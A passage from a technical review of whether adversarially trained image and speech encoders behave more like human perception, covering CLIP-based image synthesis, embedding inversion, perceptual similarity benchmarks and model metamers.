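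Other networks scored the drawings. One, trained on photographs that people had rated, predicts aesthetic ratings from 1 to 10. Two further CLIP models each chose a caption for every drawing from the 100, so guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Encoder | Augmentation | Aesthetic score | Right caption, ConvNeXt judge | Right caption, ViT-H/14 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | No | 3.70 | 2% | 1% |
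| CLIPAG | No | 3.98 | 19% | 32% |
| Standard CLIP | Yes | 4.14 | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 4.31 | 52% | 72% |

Without augmentation, the drawings made with standard CLIP carry almost no information about their captions, at least for these judges. Adversarial training helps a lot, but augmentation helps more. Standard CLIP with augmentation beats CLIPAG without it on every score in the table. With augmentation, adversarial training adds 21 percentage points according to one judge and 2 according to the other.

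CLIPAG can also produce pictures pixel by pixel, without curves or a separate image generator. Ganz and Elad sample blurry blobs of colour from a simple statistical model of tiny photographs and choose the sample that best fits the caption. They then follow the gradient for 1,000 steps, again with augmentation. Many of the results are recognisable scenes, such as a castle on a hill or a harbour with boats. Starting from random noise also gave meaningful pictures, unlike most of the attempts by Salvatore and colleagues with robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. The augmentation may explain part of the difference.

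The failures include pictures that look like cartoons, pictures that don't fit their captions, and pictures in which the optimisation writes words from the caption, such as "fiesta" or "tower". Writing these words into the image is a good way to raise CLIP's score, and a person would recognise them, but the picture then shows little about how the encoder represents a fiesta.

Ganz and Elad also trained with a limit of 2/255 on the change to each pixel value instead of the Euclidean limit. The pictures had similar characteristics, although Ganz and Elad found the Euclidean ones more pleasing. This further suggests that sparsity, which only the per-pixel limit encourages, isn't what makes the pictures recognisable.

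### Training against the encoder's own false positives

CLIPAG's dependence on augmentation suggests that its gradients are only partly readable. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, draw this conclusion themselves and try to fix the problem with a model they call CLIP-JEM. It treats similarity as a statement about probability:

$$p(x,t) = \frac{e^{\cos(f(x),\,g(t))}}{Z}$$

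Here $Z$ is an unknown constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The pair's energy is the negative of its similarity, so a probable pair has low energy. Under this reading, a noise image that scores highly for "a photo of a dog" is a serious error, because the model treats it as a likely photograph of a dog.

Training searches for such images by starting with random noise and following the encoder's gradient for 50 steps to make the noise more similar to a caption. It then adjusts the encoder so that the resulting image scores low for the caption and the real image scores high. Ganz and Elad combine this energy loss with the adversarial loss from CLIPAG, which stops small changes from lowering a good image's score. The energy loss stops bad images from scoring well, which ordinary adversarial training does little to prevent because it only uses images close to real ones.

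The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of two sets of pictures differ. Here, one set is 30,000 pictures generated for captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the other is real pictures. The models below all use the same convolutional network, a large ConvNeXt.

| Model | Augmentation | FID (lower is better) | Similarity to caption (higher is better) |
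|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |

CLIP-JEM's pictures are much closer to real photographs, even without augmentation. CLIPAG with augmentation still gets the highest similarity to the caption, as measured by another CLIP model. Ganz and Elad think augmentation leads to unrealistic pictures that fit the caption very well. If so, a high similarity score is a poor guide to whether a person would accept the picture as showing what the caption describes.

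They also trained briefly with each loss alone and compared the images generated for 16 captions. The energy loss alone produced no meaningful images. The adversarial loss alone produced meaningful but unrealistic images, and the two losses together produced the best images. So in this set-up, adversarial training makes the content recognisable and the energy loss makes it look realistic, though a longer run with the energy loss alone might have done better.

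Architecture also affects image quality. A CLIP-JEM transformer had an FID of 68.3, against 34.8 for a convolutional network of about the same size. Both were trained with the same losses, so the presence or absence of adversarial training can't explain the difference. Ganz and Elad suggest that convolutional networks have a better built-in bias towards natural images.

CLIP-JEM also scores images of noise more sensibly than standard CLIP. Standard CLIP gave edited photographs an average similarity of 0.30 to their captions and gave noise 0.20. An attack with a limit of 2/255 reversed the order, with the photographs scoring 0.21 and the noise 0.30. CLIP-JEM's scores hardly changed under the same attack (0.20 for the photographs and 0.10 for the noise). When Ganz and Elad blended noise into the photographs, standard CLIP at first gave the noisier versions higher scores, while CLIP-JEM's scores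 fell, as a person's presumably would.

Neither loss adds knowledge that CLIP lacked. On a benchmark of complicated captions, the largest CLIP-JEM did better than the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 at giving objects the right colours (0.57 against 0.51), but worse at placing them correctly relative to each other (0.08 against 0.13), which is a known weakness of standard CLIP.

### Rebuilding images from embeddings and captions

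A gradient shows how an encoder responds to changes in one picture. To see what an embedding retains, researchers use inversion, the search for an input whose embedding matches a given one. Croce and colleagues did this with standard encoders and with encoders fine-tuned by FARE and TeCoA at a limit of 4/255. For a photograph $x$, they look for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \cos\big(f(x'), f(x)\big)$$

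The search starts from a plain grey image with faint noise and takes 500 gradient steps, staying within a Euclidean distance of 100 from the start. That distance is large enough to change every colour value by about a quarter of its full range. The search uses no augmentation, and its objective doesn't reward natural-looking images. The original photograph would be a perfect solution, but the search uses only the photograph's embedding, which has just 640 numbers in the main experiments.

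The image produced with standard CLIP looks like noise, while those produced with the robust encoders resemble the photograph, with the right subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes small details such as lettering. The TeCoA images are slightly sharper than the FARE ones. Because FARE uses no captions or labels, and would leave the encoder unchanged without perturbations, its result is the strongest evidence here that adversarial training itself causes the difference.

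Repeating the search from different random starts produces images that differ mainly by small shifts or mirroring. Croce and colleagues read this as a sign that the encoder captures meaning and ignores the rest, as humans do. This is only partly convincing, because people recognise a mirrored photograph as the same scene but can also tell left from right, and the embedding apparently keeps little information about left and right.

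The same search works with a caption if $g(t)$ replaces $f(x)$. Standard CLIP again produces mostly noise. The robust encoders produce pictures with clear features of the caption's subject, including well-known paintings and public figures that appeared in CLIP's original training data. These pictures are less realistic than the ones rebuilt from photographs. Croce and colleagues suspect that the cause is the modality gap, which is the tendency of CLIP's image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions of the shared space. Because of this gap, a caption's embedding may lie where no photograph's embedding does.

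They reconstructed 100 COCO photographs with each encoder, then used several encoders to measure how similar the results were to the originals. Standard CLIP's noisy reconstructions have an average similarity of 0.99 when measured with standard CLIP, but only 0.07 when measured with DINO, an image encoder trained without captions or labels. With DINO, the FARE reconstructions score 0.43 and the TeCoA reconstructions 0.49. DINO wasn't used to produce any of these images and isn't adversarially trained, so it provides a reasonable check on their visual judgment. But DINO can also be fooled by noise in images reconstructed from it. Those images score 1.00 when measured with DINO and only 0.26 with standard CLIP.

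### Recognisable pictures from standard CLIP

The CLIPDraw scores cast doubt on whether robustness is what makes the synthesised images readable, because augmentation raised the scores more than adversarial training did. Similarly, when Croce and colleagues optimised 32 randomly altered views of each picture at once, standard CLIP produced interpretable pictures from captions, although these had more fine-grained noise than those from the robust encoders.

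Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, go much further with standard CLIP. They don't adjust the pixels directly. They build the image as a sum of components $P_r$ at many resolutions $r$, from a single block of colour (1×1) up to the full 224×224:

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

A tanh function keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. The method optimises all the components at once to increase the image's similarity to a caption. At every step, it also shifts the image randomly by up to 56 pixels and adds random noise. After 100 steps, it produces coherent pictures of volcanoes, city streets and national flags, using encoders without adversarial training.

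The method changes which image the search reaches, but it doesn't rule out adversarial images, because the full-resolution component could still produce any pattern of noise. Part of the reason for the change is probably arithmetic. One cell of a 7×7 component covers 32×32 pixels, and its gradient is roughly the sum of the gradients at those 1,024 pixels. Suppose each pixel's gradient has a consistent part of 1 and a random part of plus or minus 10. The random part is larger at any single pixel, but in the sum the consistent parts add up to 1,024, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave about 320. The coarse components therefore follow the part of the gradient that large areas share, which is more likely to show an object. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method works so well.

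Searching for an image by optimising pixels directly gave noise. Adding the random alterations and averaging over three CLIP models gave some structure, and also adding the multiple resolutions gave a coherent picture. The method needed both the resolutions and the alterations, but it worked with a single CLIP model. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. The method also rebuilt photographs from standard CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers, recovering their main elements, layout and style.

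Standard CLIP's embeddings evidently hold a lot of visual information that people can recognise once a search recovers it, so a recognisable picture is not evidence that the encoder used to produce it is robust. Both natural pictures and noise images match any given embedding, and a plain search with standard CLIP ends at a noise image.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that in a plain search over pixels where only the encoder differs, the adversarially trained encoder produces recognisable images and the standard one doesn't. The robust encoders also kept some advantage when both kinds of encoder were used with augmentation. The random noise in Fort and Whitaker's method is close to randomized smoothing, so their search gains some robustness even though the encoder has none. Their use of multiple resolutions, by contrast, is an assumption about images that would be the same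 for any encoder.

Adversarial training changes how the encoder responds to images that don't depict a given visual concept. It doesn't seem to supply the concepts themselves, since standard CLIP already has them. An encoder that represents a noise image almost identically to a photograph of a harbour differs from human vision in an important way, even if a clever search can extract a good image of a harbour from it. FARE and TeCoA reduced that difference in the searches that Croce and colleagues ran. They can't have removed it if robust CLIP resembles the robust classifiers that Salvatore and colleagues studied, which still accepted vast numbers of unrecognisable images.

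### Who judged the pictures

Nobody in these experiments asked people to say what the pictures show. The researchers judged CLIPAG's gradients, the heatmaps and the comparison of CLIP-JEM's losses by eye. Fort and Whitaker judged most of their results the same way. They add that the mix of coarse and fine detail in a generated image matches that of natural images, but a sum of components at many resolutions probably tends towards such a mix whatever the encoder. Networks scored the CLIPDraw pictures, the COCO pictures and the reconstructions. The aesthetic score comes closest to human judgement because its network was trained on people's ratings, but those people rated photographs, and a drawing can be attractive without showing what the caption describes.

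Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, show how much a network's interpretation of an image can differ from a person's. They applied Fort and Whitaker's method to Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also takes images, without adversarially training it. For each of more than 100 concepts, they recorded the activations the concept's name produces at a layer, then searched for an image that produces similar activations at the same layer. They asked GPT-5 what each image showed and told it the category, such as "animal".

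With the hint, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons at the first layer. However, there were only four seasons to test, and guessing among them at random would succeed a quarter of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some images contained the written name of the concept or a description of it. The success rate fell sharply in the middle layers of Gemma but not in those of InternVL 3. Wybitul and colleagues warn that people would not easily recognise many of the images that GPT-5 did.

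That warning applies to every automatic score in this area, including those that favour the robust encoders. A stronger test would show people the pictures briefly and ask them to choose among several captions, much as Gaziv and colleagues did with image classifiers. Croce and colleagues made a different human comparison for robust CLIP, checking its similarity judgements against people's.

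## Robust image encoders as measures of perceived similarity

An encoder can measure the similarity of two images by how close their embeddings are. Comparing these measurements with people's judgements of the same images tests human alignment without requiring anyone to interpret a gradient or a synthesised picture. Croce and colleagues ran this test on CLIP encoders fine-tuned with FARE and TeCoA. The robust encoders matched human judgements more often than the originals, even on unaltered images, where adversarial training usually makes a model worse. It is less clear how much of the gain is due to robustness itself.

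### A single trial

The usual distance between two images $x$ and $x'$ is

$$d(x,x') = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

where $f$ is the encoder. In a two-alternative forced choice, the encoder's choice is whichever candidate image is at the smaller distance from the reference.

Suppose the reference shows a white teapot. Candidate A shows a white teapot from another side, and candidate B shows a blue one in the original position. If the cosine similarities to the reference are 0.81 for A and 0.77 for B, the distances are 0.19 and 0.23, so A is the encoder's choice. The trial counts as correct if people also chose A, and guessing would be correct on half the trials. Only the order of the similarities matters, so 0.95 for A and 0.20 for B would give the same result.

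An attacker can change the reference slightly, so that its similarity is 0.74 to A and 0.79 to B. The encoder's choice then switches to B, although a person would still see the same teapot. Accuracy under attack is the share of trials in which the choice stays correct despite the worst change the attacker can find.

### What people judged

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced the NIGHTS dataset (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity). Each trial has a reference image and two candidates, all generated by Stable Diffusion from one prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. The images therefore share a subject but differ in things like pose, viewpoint, colour or the number of objects. Online workers chose the candidate that was more like the reference.

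Fu and colleagues started with 100,000 triplets and collected votes over ten rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as the votes were no longer unanimous. They kept the 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes. A NIGHTS label therefore records a quick judgement that people share, and a perfect measure could score close to 100%. The dataset doesn't test how well a measure works on triplets people disagree about.

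BAPPS, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset, covers smaller differences. Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They made two distorted versions of each 64×64-pixel image patch and asked people which was closer to the original. Some distortions are simple, such as noise, blur or compression, and others come from software that sharpens, colours or interpolates images. The patches are small so that people judge low-level appearance more than content.

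Five people judged each test trial, and Zhang and colleagues kept trials even when the judges disagreed. A measure's score on a trial is the share of judges who made the same choice. If four of the five chose A, a measure that chooses A scores 0.8. A person who chooses A with probability 0.8 would score $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ on average. People score 73.9% by this method, and a measure that always makes the majority choice can score higher. Croce and colleagues don't state their scoring rule, but most of their scores fall between 65% and 75%, which suggests they used the same one.

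### Agreement without further tuning

Croce and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255 on the change to each pixel value, then tested them against human similarity judgements without training on any such judgements. They also applied FARE to DINO and its successor DINOv2. They could not use TeCoA on these two models because it needs a text encoder, which they lack.

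| Encoder | NIGHTS, original | NIGHTS, FARE | NIGHTS, TeCoA | BAPPS, original | BAPPS, FARE | BAPPS, TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 69.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 91.9% | 68.3% | 74.1% | 74.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% | 68.2% | 74.0% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.1% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
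| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 90.9% | – | 71.5% | 74.4% | – |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 85.7% | 88.4% | – | 67.2% | 73.5% | – |

Every robust encoder beat its original version on both datasets. The NIGHTS test set has 2,120 triplets according to *DiffSim* (2024), so with FARE's gain of six points, ViT-B/32 matches human judgments on about 127 more triplets. DINO's gain of 0.7 points is about 15 triplets. A score near 90% on a test set of this size has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so DINO's gain on NIGHTS could be chance. Its gain of 2.9 points on BAPPS is much less likely to be chance, because that test set has about 36,000 triplets.

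The choice of encoder matters about as much as robustness. ViT-L/14 is the largest of the CLIP models but has the lowest scores. It gains as much from adversarial training as the others, but on NIGHTS its FARE version only matches the original ConvNeXt-B and scores three points below the original DINO.

Under attack, the differences are much larger. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, the original CLIP encoders got essentially no NIGHTS trials right and DINO got 1.1%. These scores are far below chance because the attack is designed to push the encoder away from the human answer in every trial. The FARE versions of CLIP scored between 65% and 74%, and the TeCoA versions between 75% and 82%. Both also withstood attacks with a Euclidean limit of 3, although their training hadn't used Euclidean attacks. On BAPPS, no untuned encoder stayed above 30% with the per-pixel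 limit, probably because the two distorted patches are often almost equally close to the original and a small change can reverse their order.

### Earlier measures

Other researchers had already built similarity measures to be robust, to agree with people, or both. *R-LPIPS* (2023) starts from LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with BAPPS. LPIPS compares the activations that two patches produce at several layers of an image classifier, using weights learned from human judgements. R-LPIPS learns these weights by adversarial training on BAPPS, without changing the classifier, an early convolutional network called AlexNet.

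*LipSim* (2023) takes a different approach and builds a network whose distances provably can't change faster than the image does:

$$|d(x_1, x_2) - d(x_1+\delta, x_2)| \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

For example, if the two candidates' distances from the reference differ by 0.3, a change of length 0.1 to the reference can narrow the gap by at most 0.2, so the choice can't flip. For a change of length 3, the bound guarantees nothing because a cosine distance is never more than 2. LipSim first learns to imitate DreamSim on ImageNet images and then trains on NIGHTS.

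Fu and colleagues built DreamSim, a similarity measure that joins the embeddings of DINO and two CLIP models. They tuned it on NIGHTS with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable corrections to a network's weights. Tuning about 0.67% of the parameters this way raised DreamSim's NIGHTS score from 90.8% to 96.2%. DreamSim has no protection against adversarial attacks.

Croce and colleagues compared these measures with their own ConvNeXt-B encoders:

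| Measure | Human judgements used in training | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, per-pixel limit 4/255 | NIGHTS, Euclidean limit 3 | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS | BAPPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% |
| LipSim, most robust version | NIGHTS | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% |
| DreamSim | NIGHTS | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% |
| CLIP, original | None | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% |
| CLIP, TeCoA | None | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% |
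| CLIP, FARE, then tuned | NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |

LipSim and R-LPIPS show that a measure can become more robust without agreeing especially well with people. LipSim was trained using DreamSim and then NIGHTS itself, yet its most robust version agrees with people less often than the original CLIP encoder, which was trained without human judgements. Both measures use simpler networks than CLIP, which complicates the comparison. But DreamSim has the highest agreement in the table and almost no robustness, so neither property requires the other.

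### Whether robustness caused the gain

Unlike the originals, the robust encoders also had extra training on ImageNet. About 55% of the categories in NIGHTS come from ImageNet labels, so that training might help on its own. The natural control would be an encoder fine-tuned on the same images without perturbations, but Croce and colleagues don't report one.

The lack of a control fine-tuned without perturbations is a serious gap for TeCoA, because its higher NIGHTS scores could come partly from the ImageNet labels. The gap matters less for FARE, which would leave CLIP unchanged without perturbations, so the original CLIP serves as the control. The 3.4 to 6.0 points that FARE adds to the CLIP encoders' NIGHTS scores must therefore come from training on perturbed images.

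That still doesn't show that the perturbations have to be adversarial. An encoder trained with the same loss to ignore random noise or blur might gain just as much, particularly on BAPPS, whose distortions include noise and blur. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning on other images would produce the same gain. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the fine-tuning data.

The NIGHTS scores were reported separately for categories that come from ImageNet and categories that don't. Averaged over the four CLIP encoders, TeCoA adds 6.3 points in both groups, while FARE adds 4.9 points on the ImageNet categories and 5.3 on the rest. Extra knowledge of ImageNet's categories therefore can't explain much of the gain, though the other categories are also everyday subjects, such as flowers, food and scenes.

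DINO provides another check because its original training already used ImageNet photographs, without their labels. Fine-tuning it with FARE adds perturbations but no new images. After fine-tuning, DINO improved clearly on BAPPS and barely, if at all, on NIGHTS. Adversarial training therefore seems to help with low-level distortions even when the model has already trained on the images. The evidence is weaker for the larger differences in NIGHTS, although DINO also had less room to improve than CLIP did.

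### A possible role for lower accuracy

Adversarial training also made the encoders worse classifiers. ViT-B/32's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 66.1% to 55.4% with FARE and to 58.3% with TeCoA. Its average accuracy on 13 other classification datasets fell from 70.4% to 53.8% with FARE and to 46.8% with TeCoA. The encoders also got worse at finding other photographs of the same landmark.

This loss could be related to the gain in similarity. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, tested 722 ImageNet classifiers, none adversarially trained, on BAPPS. As classification accuracy increased, agreement with people first rose and then fell. The best scores came from networks that classified only 20% to 40% of images correctly. The highest, 70.2%, came from shallow networks whose training had stopped early. EfficientNet-B5,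 with 66.3% classification accuracy, scored 67.2%.

A network that classifies very well may learn to ignore differences that people notice, such as a change of colour that doesn't affect the class. Adversarial fine-tuning might partly undo this by damaging the classifier, in which case other kinds of damage could help too. The low scores of ViT-L/14 would fit this explanation, since larger models tend to be better classifiers, but its training data also differed from that of the other CLIP models.

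Lower accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the gain. The robust CLIP encoders scored about 74% on BAPPS, well above the best network of Kumar and colleagues, although Kumar and colleagues computed distances from activations at several layers, while Croce and colleagues used only the final embedding. Kumar and colleagues also found no correlation between a classifier's sensitivity to distortions and its agreement with people. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that robust encoders do better just because small distortions affect them less.

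### What tuning on human judgements changes

If adversarial training gave an encoder new information, the advantage should survive further training. Croce and colleagues tested this by tuning both the original and robust encoders on unperturbed images from NIGHTS. With LoRA, the original ConvNeXt-B reached 95.4%, the FARE version 95.3% and the TeCoA version 95.0%. For the two ViT-B encoders, the FARE versions stayed ahead of the originals by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

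They also froze the encoders and trained a small network on top of the embeddings. The original ConvNeXt-B then reached only 90.2%, while the FARE and TeCoA versions reached 92.5% and 94.5%. So the original encoder's distances can match human judgements on NIGHTS almost as well as those of the robust encoders, but only after small changes inside the encoder. Adversarial training makes much of that adjustment without human judgements. Similarly, in image synthesis, standard CLIP already held recognisable visual information that a plain search did not recover.

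LoRA tuning on NIGHTS doesn't fully replace adversarial training when the encoders are tested on a different dataset. After the same tuning, the original CLIP encoders scored between 71% and 72% on BAPPS, and the robust ones scored between 74% and 75%. BAPPS is a better test of general alignment than NIGHTS because none of these encoders had trained on BAPPS.

### Other kinds of human judgement

NIGHTS and BAPPS mostly concern appearance. THINGS depends more on what the objects are, because people pick the odd one out of three photographs drawn from 1,854 kinds of object. Random guessing would match their choices a third of the time. Adversarial training did little to improve agreement with people on THINGS in ConvNeXt-B, the one encoder that Croce and colleagues tested. The original agreed with people on 50.7% of trials, the FARE version on 51.2% and the TeCoA version on 48.1%. DreamSim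 scored 47.5%. Fu and colleagues had already found that tuning on NIGHTS lowers agreement on THINGS, so an encoder can evidently get better at matching human judgments of appearance while getting worse at matching judgments of concepts.

Comparisons across many models also show no general link between robustness and similarity to humans. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, measured the robustness of 118 vision models and compared it with their scores on Brain-Score, a library of tests based on primate brain recordings, human behaviour and performance on engineering tasks. The average behavioural score explained about 7% of the variation in robustness to the weakest attack. It had no significant relationship with robustness to stronger attacks, and many individual behavioural tests correlated negatively. Some of the strongest positive correlations came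 from tests of whether a model goes by an object's shape when its shape and texture conflict, as people tend to do. Croce and colleagues suggest that a stronger reliance on shape could be one reason for their results. These correlations can't show what adversarial training does to a given model, because the 118 models differ in many other ways.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255, on images that the classifiers disagreed about. They took two classifiers at a time and searched the inputs of the image generator BigGAN for images that one classifier confidently labeled as, for example, a lion and the other as a race car. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.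 The majority choice of the other nine judges predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, so the images were not just ambiguous.

Each classifier agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images made to target it. The average across the four had to be 50%, because two of them give opposite answers on each image and a person can agree with only one. But one classifier could have agreed with people far more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier agreed with them at least 85% of the time.

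The results are easier to interpret for classifiers that weren't used to generate the images. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers and found that they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these 17 didn't agree with people significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that the generated images can lie well outside the small neighbourhoods around natural images that adversarial training covers.

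All 21 classifiers were robust, so this experiment can't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to people's judgments than standard training would have. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), which compared robust and standard classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs. When the two disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust classifier.

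## Speech and hearing networks, tested with model metamers

Engstrom and colleagues matched the representations of two pictures and judged the results by eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran a related matching procedure as an experiment with human participants, on speech networks as well as image networks. Their paper is the main evidence on whether adversarial training makes a hearing network more like a human listener. They found that it does, but that a network's robustness poorly predicts how human-like it is.

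### How to make a metamer

In colour science, two lights are metamers if they differ physically but look identical because they produce the same response in the eye. Similarly, a model metamer is an input that differs from another input but produces the same activations at one stage of a network.

To make one for a speech network, Feather and colleagues take a recording of speech and note its activations $A$ at one stage. They then start from very quiet white noise, whose activations at that stage are $A'$, and change the noise to minimise

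$$\frac{\lVert A - A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

This number is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the noise activates nothing. Gradient descent changes only the waveform, over 24,000 steps. The maximum step length halves every 3,000 steps, ending at 1/128 of its initial value. The procedure does not reward results that sound like speech, because such a reward could hide what the network ignores.

A metamer's activations never match the original's exactly, so each metamer must pass two checks before listeners hear it. First, its activations must match the original's better than chance on three measures (two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio). Feather and colleagues estimated chance from a million random pairs of training recordings. Second, the network must give the metamer the same word label as the original. A metamer that passes the first check usually passes the second, because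 each stage works only from the output of earlier ones, so a match at one stage carries through to the end. Stages before the matched one can still respond quite differently to the two sounds.

If a metamer passes, the network has discarded the differences between the metamer and the original sound by the matched stage, so it is invariant to them. Listeners who share this invariance should hear the same word in both sounds. If they hear noise in the metamer, the network has discarded information that people need to recognize the word.

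Feather and colleagues ask listeners only to identify the word, not to find the two sounds indistinguishable. A network trained only to recognise words can reasonably ignore who is speaking, while a person would notice a change of voice. Passing this test is necessary for sharing human invariances, but proves little by itself. A stage that copied its input would always pass, because its only metamer would be the original recording. Late stages are more informative because the network has had the most opportunity to discard information by then.

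### A model ear and 793 words

The networks begin with a fixed model of the ear. As McDermott (2021) describes in a lecture, standard models of the ear split a sound into frequency bands with a bank of filters, then apply a nonlinear step. The result is a cochleagram, which shows how strong the sound is in each band over time. Only the convolutional network after this front end learns from data. Feather and colleagues used two such networks. CochCNN9 has nine stages, and CochResNet50 uses ResNet50, a common architecture for images.

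The task is to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip, out of 793 possible words. The experiment used 400 clips of clean speech, each with a different target word. Online participants typed their answers into a box that suggested matching words from the list. This test is much stricter than the equivalent image experiment, which had only 16 categories. Random guesses would be right about 0.13% of the time in the word test and 6% in the image test, where having so few categories also meant that a badly distorted picture could still give enough of a hint.

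Each participant heard only one version of each clip, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having heard the original. About 20 people took part in each of six experiments, after a headphone check and some practice. On natural clips, they did about as well as listeners in an earlier laboratory study, who got 86% right.

### Metamers of ordinary speech networks

For both architectures, people recognised far fewer metamers from late stages than from early ones, although the network that produced them still labelled them correctly. The late-stage metamers sound like noise, so these networks, though good at recognising spoken words, represent some noises almost exactly as they represent a word. The noisy reconstructions by Croce and colleagues showed that standard CLIP has the same problem with images.

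Image networks, including four trained without labels, gave similar results. In those experiments, people's ability to recognise a metamer was not related to how closely its activations matched the original's, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the failures.

The architecture explains part of the problem. Many networks reduce the resolution of their activations by pooling, without first filtering out rapid variation. That variation then reappears as a false slow pattern, an effect called aliasing. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and others, 2019) found that changes to reduce aliasing made auditory metamers easier to recognise, although those from the deepest layers remained unrecognisable.

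### Adversarial training at two places

Feather and colleagues then trained the speech networks adversarially, perturbing either the waveform or the cochleagram. As a control, they trained other networks on random perturbations of the same size.

The waveform perturbations were limited either to a change of at most 0.002 in each sample or to a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 or 1 over the whole clip. A two-second clip at 20,000 samples per second has 40,000 samples, so changing every sample by 0.002 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.4. The Euclidean limit of 1 therefore allows the largest overall change.

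The table below compares how often people recognised the metamers. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) range from 0, if the type of training made no difference, to 1, if it explains all the variation left after removing other known effects.

| Perturbations in training | Compared with standard training | Compared with random perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Better in four of five cases (0.33 or more), no difference in the fifth | Better in every case (0.20 or more) |
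| Cochleagram | Better in every case (0.84 or more) | Better in every case (0.88 or more) |

The one failure was CochResNet50 with the largest waveform limit. The same limit did help CochCNN9, so it isn't simply too large for speech.

In a direct comparison, adversarial training with cochleagram perturbations also produced more recognisable metamers than training with waveform perturbations, for both architectures. Even so, many metamers from late stages remained unrecognisable, and for every network people recognised them less accurately than natural speech.

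Feather and colleagues conclude that perturbing an intermediate stage may sometimes work better than perturbing the input. Distances between cochleagrams may better reflect what listeners notice than distances between waveforms, since a cochleagram resembles the ear's own analysis of sound. But the attacks may also have differed in strength, because a limit of 1 on a waveform isn't equivalent to a limit of 1 on a cochleagram, and the experiment didn't adjust for the difference.

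Extending this result to the hidden layers of a language model would also be risky. The cochleagram is an intermediate stage, but it is fixed and modelled on human hearing, so training can't rescale it to make a perturbation less harmful, as it can with a learned layer.

The random controls show that small random changes can't replace small adversarial ones. This is compatible with the work on randomized smoothing, where random noise was enough to produce readable gradients, because that noise was much larger. For example, one of the image networks had a Euclidean limit of 3, which comes to about 0.008 per value when spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a picture. Kaur and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The controls don't show what much larger noise would do.

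Adversarial training had a similar effect on image networks, and random perturbations again had no such benefit. Feather and colleagues also tried to improve a standard image network's metamers by penalising unsmooth pictures during the search. People recognised more of these metamers, but still fewer than those from the adversarially trained network. In Ganz and Elad's CLIPDraw experiments, by contrast, a better search helped more than adversarial training. It isn't obvious what the equivalent of a smoothness penalty would be for sound.

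These results agree with the manifold account's prediction that a search using a robust speech network should move towards recognisable sound. They don't fit an explanation based on sparsity, since the largest gains came from training with Euclidean limits. But the test is indirect, because a metamer search matches all the activations at one stage of the network rather than following the gradient of one word's score.

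### Recognition by other networks

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the other networks in the same modality. The other speech networks recognised more metamers from the adversarially trained versions of CochResNet50 than from the standard one. The difference was significant for both kinds of perturbation, with stronger evidence for cochleagram perturbations. Across 144 network stages, how often people recognised a stage's metamers correlated strongly with how often other networks did.

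This suggests that a standard network has many invariances that neither people nor other networks share. Adversarial training removes some of them. If it had replaced them with new ones peculiar to the network, other networks would not have recognised the metamers any better. Adversarial training could therefore make a network's metamers more recognisable just by removing its peculiar invariances, without teaching it which features of speech people use.

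All of the speech networks share a model of the ear and a task, which probably makes their metamers easier for one another to recognise. Feather and colleagues suggest that the shared ear model is one reason metamers from the standard speech network transferred better than those from the standard image network.

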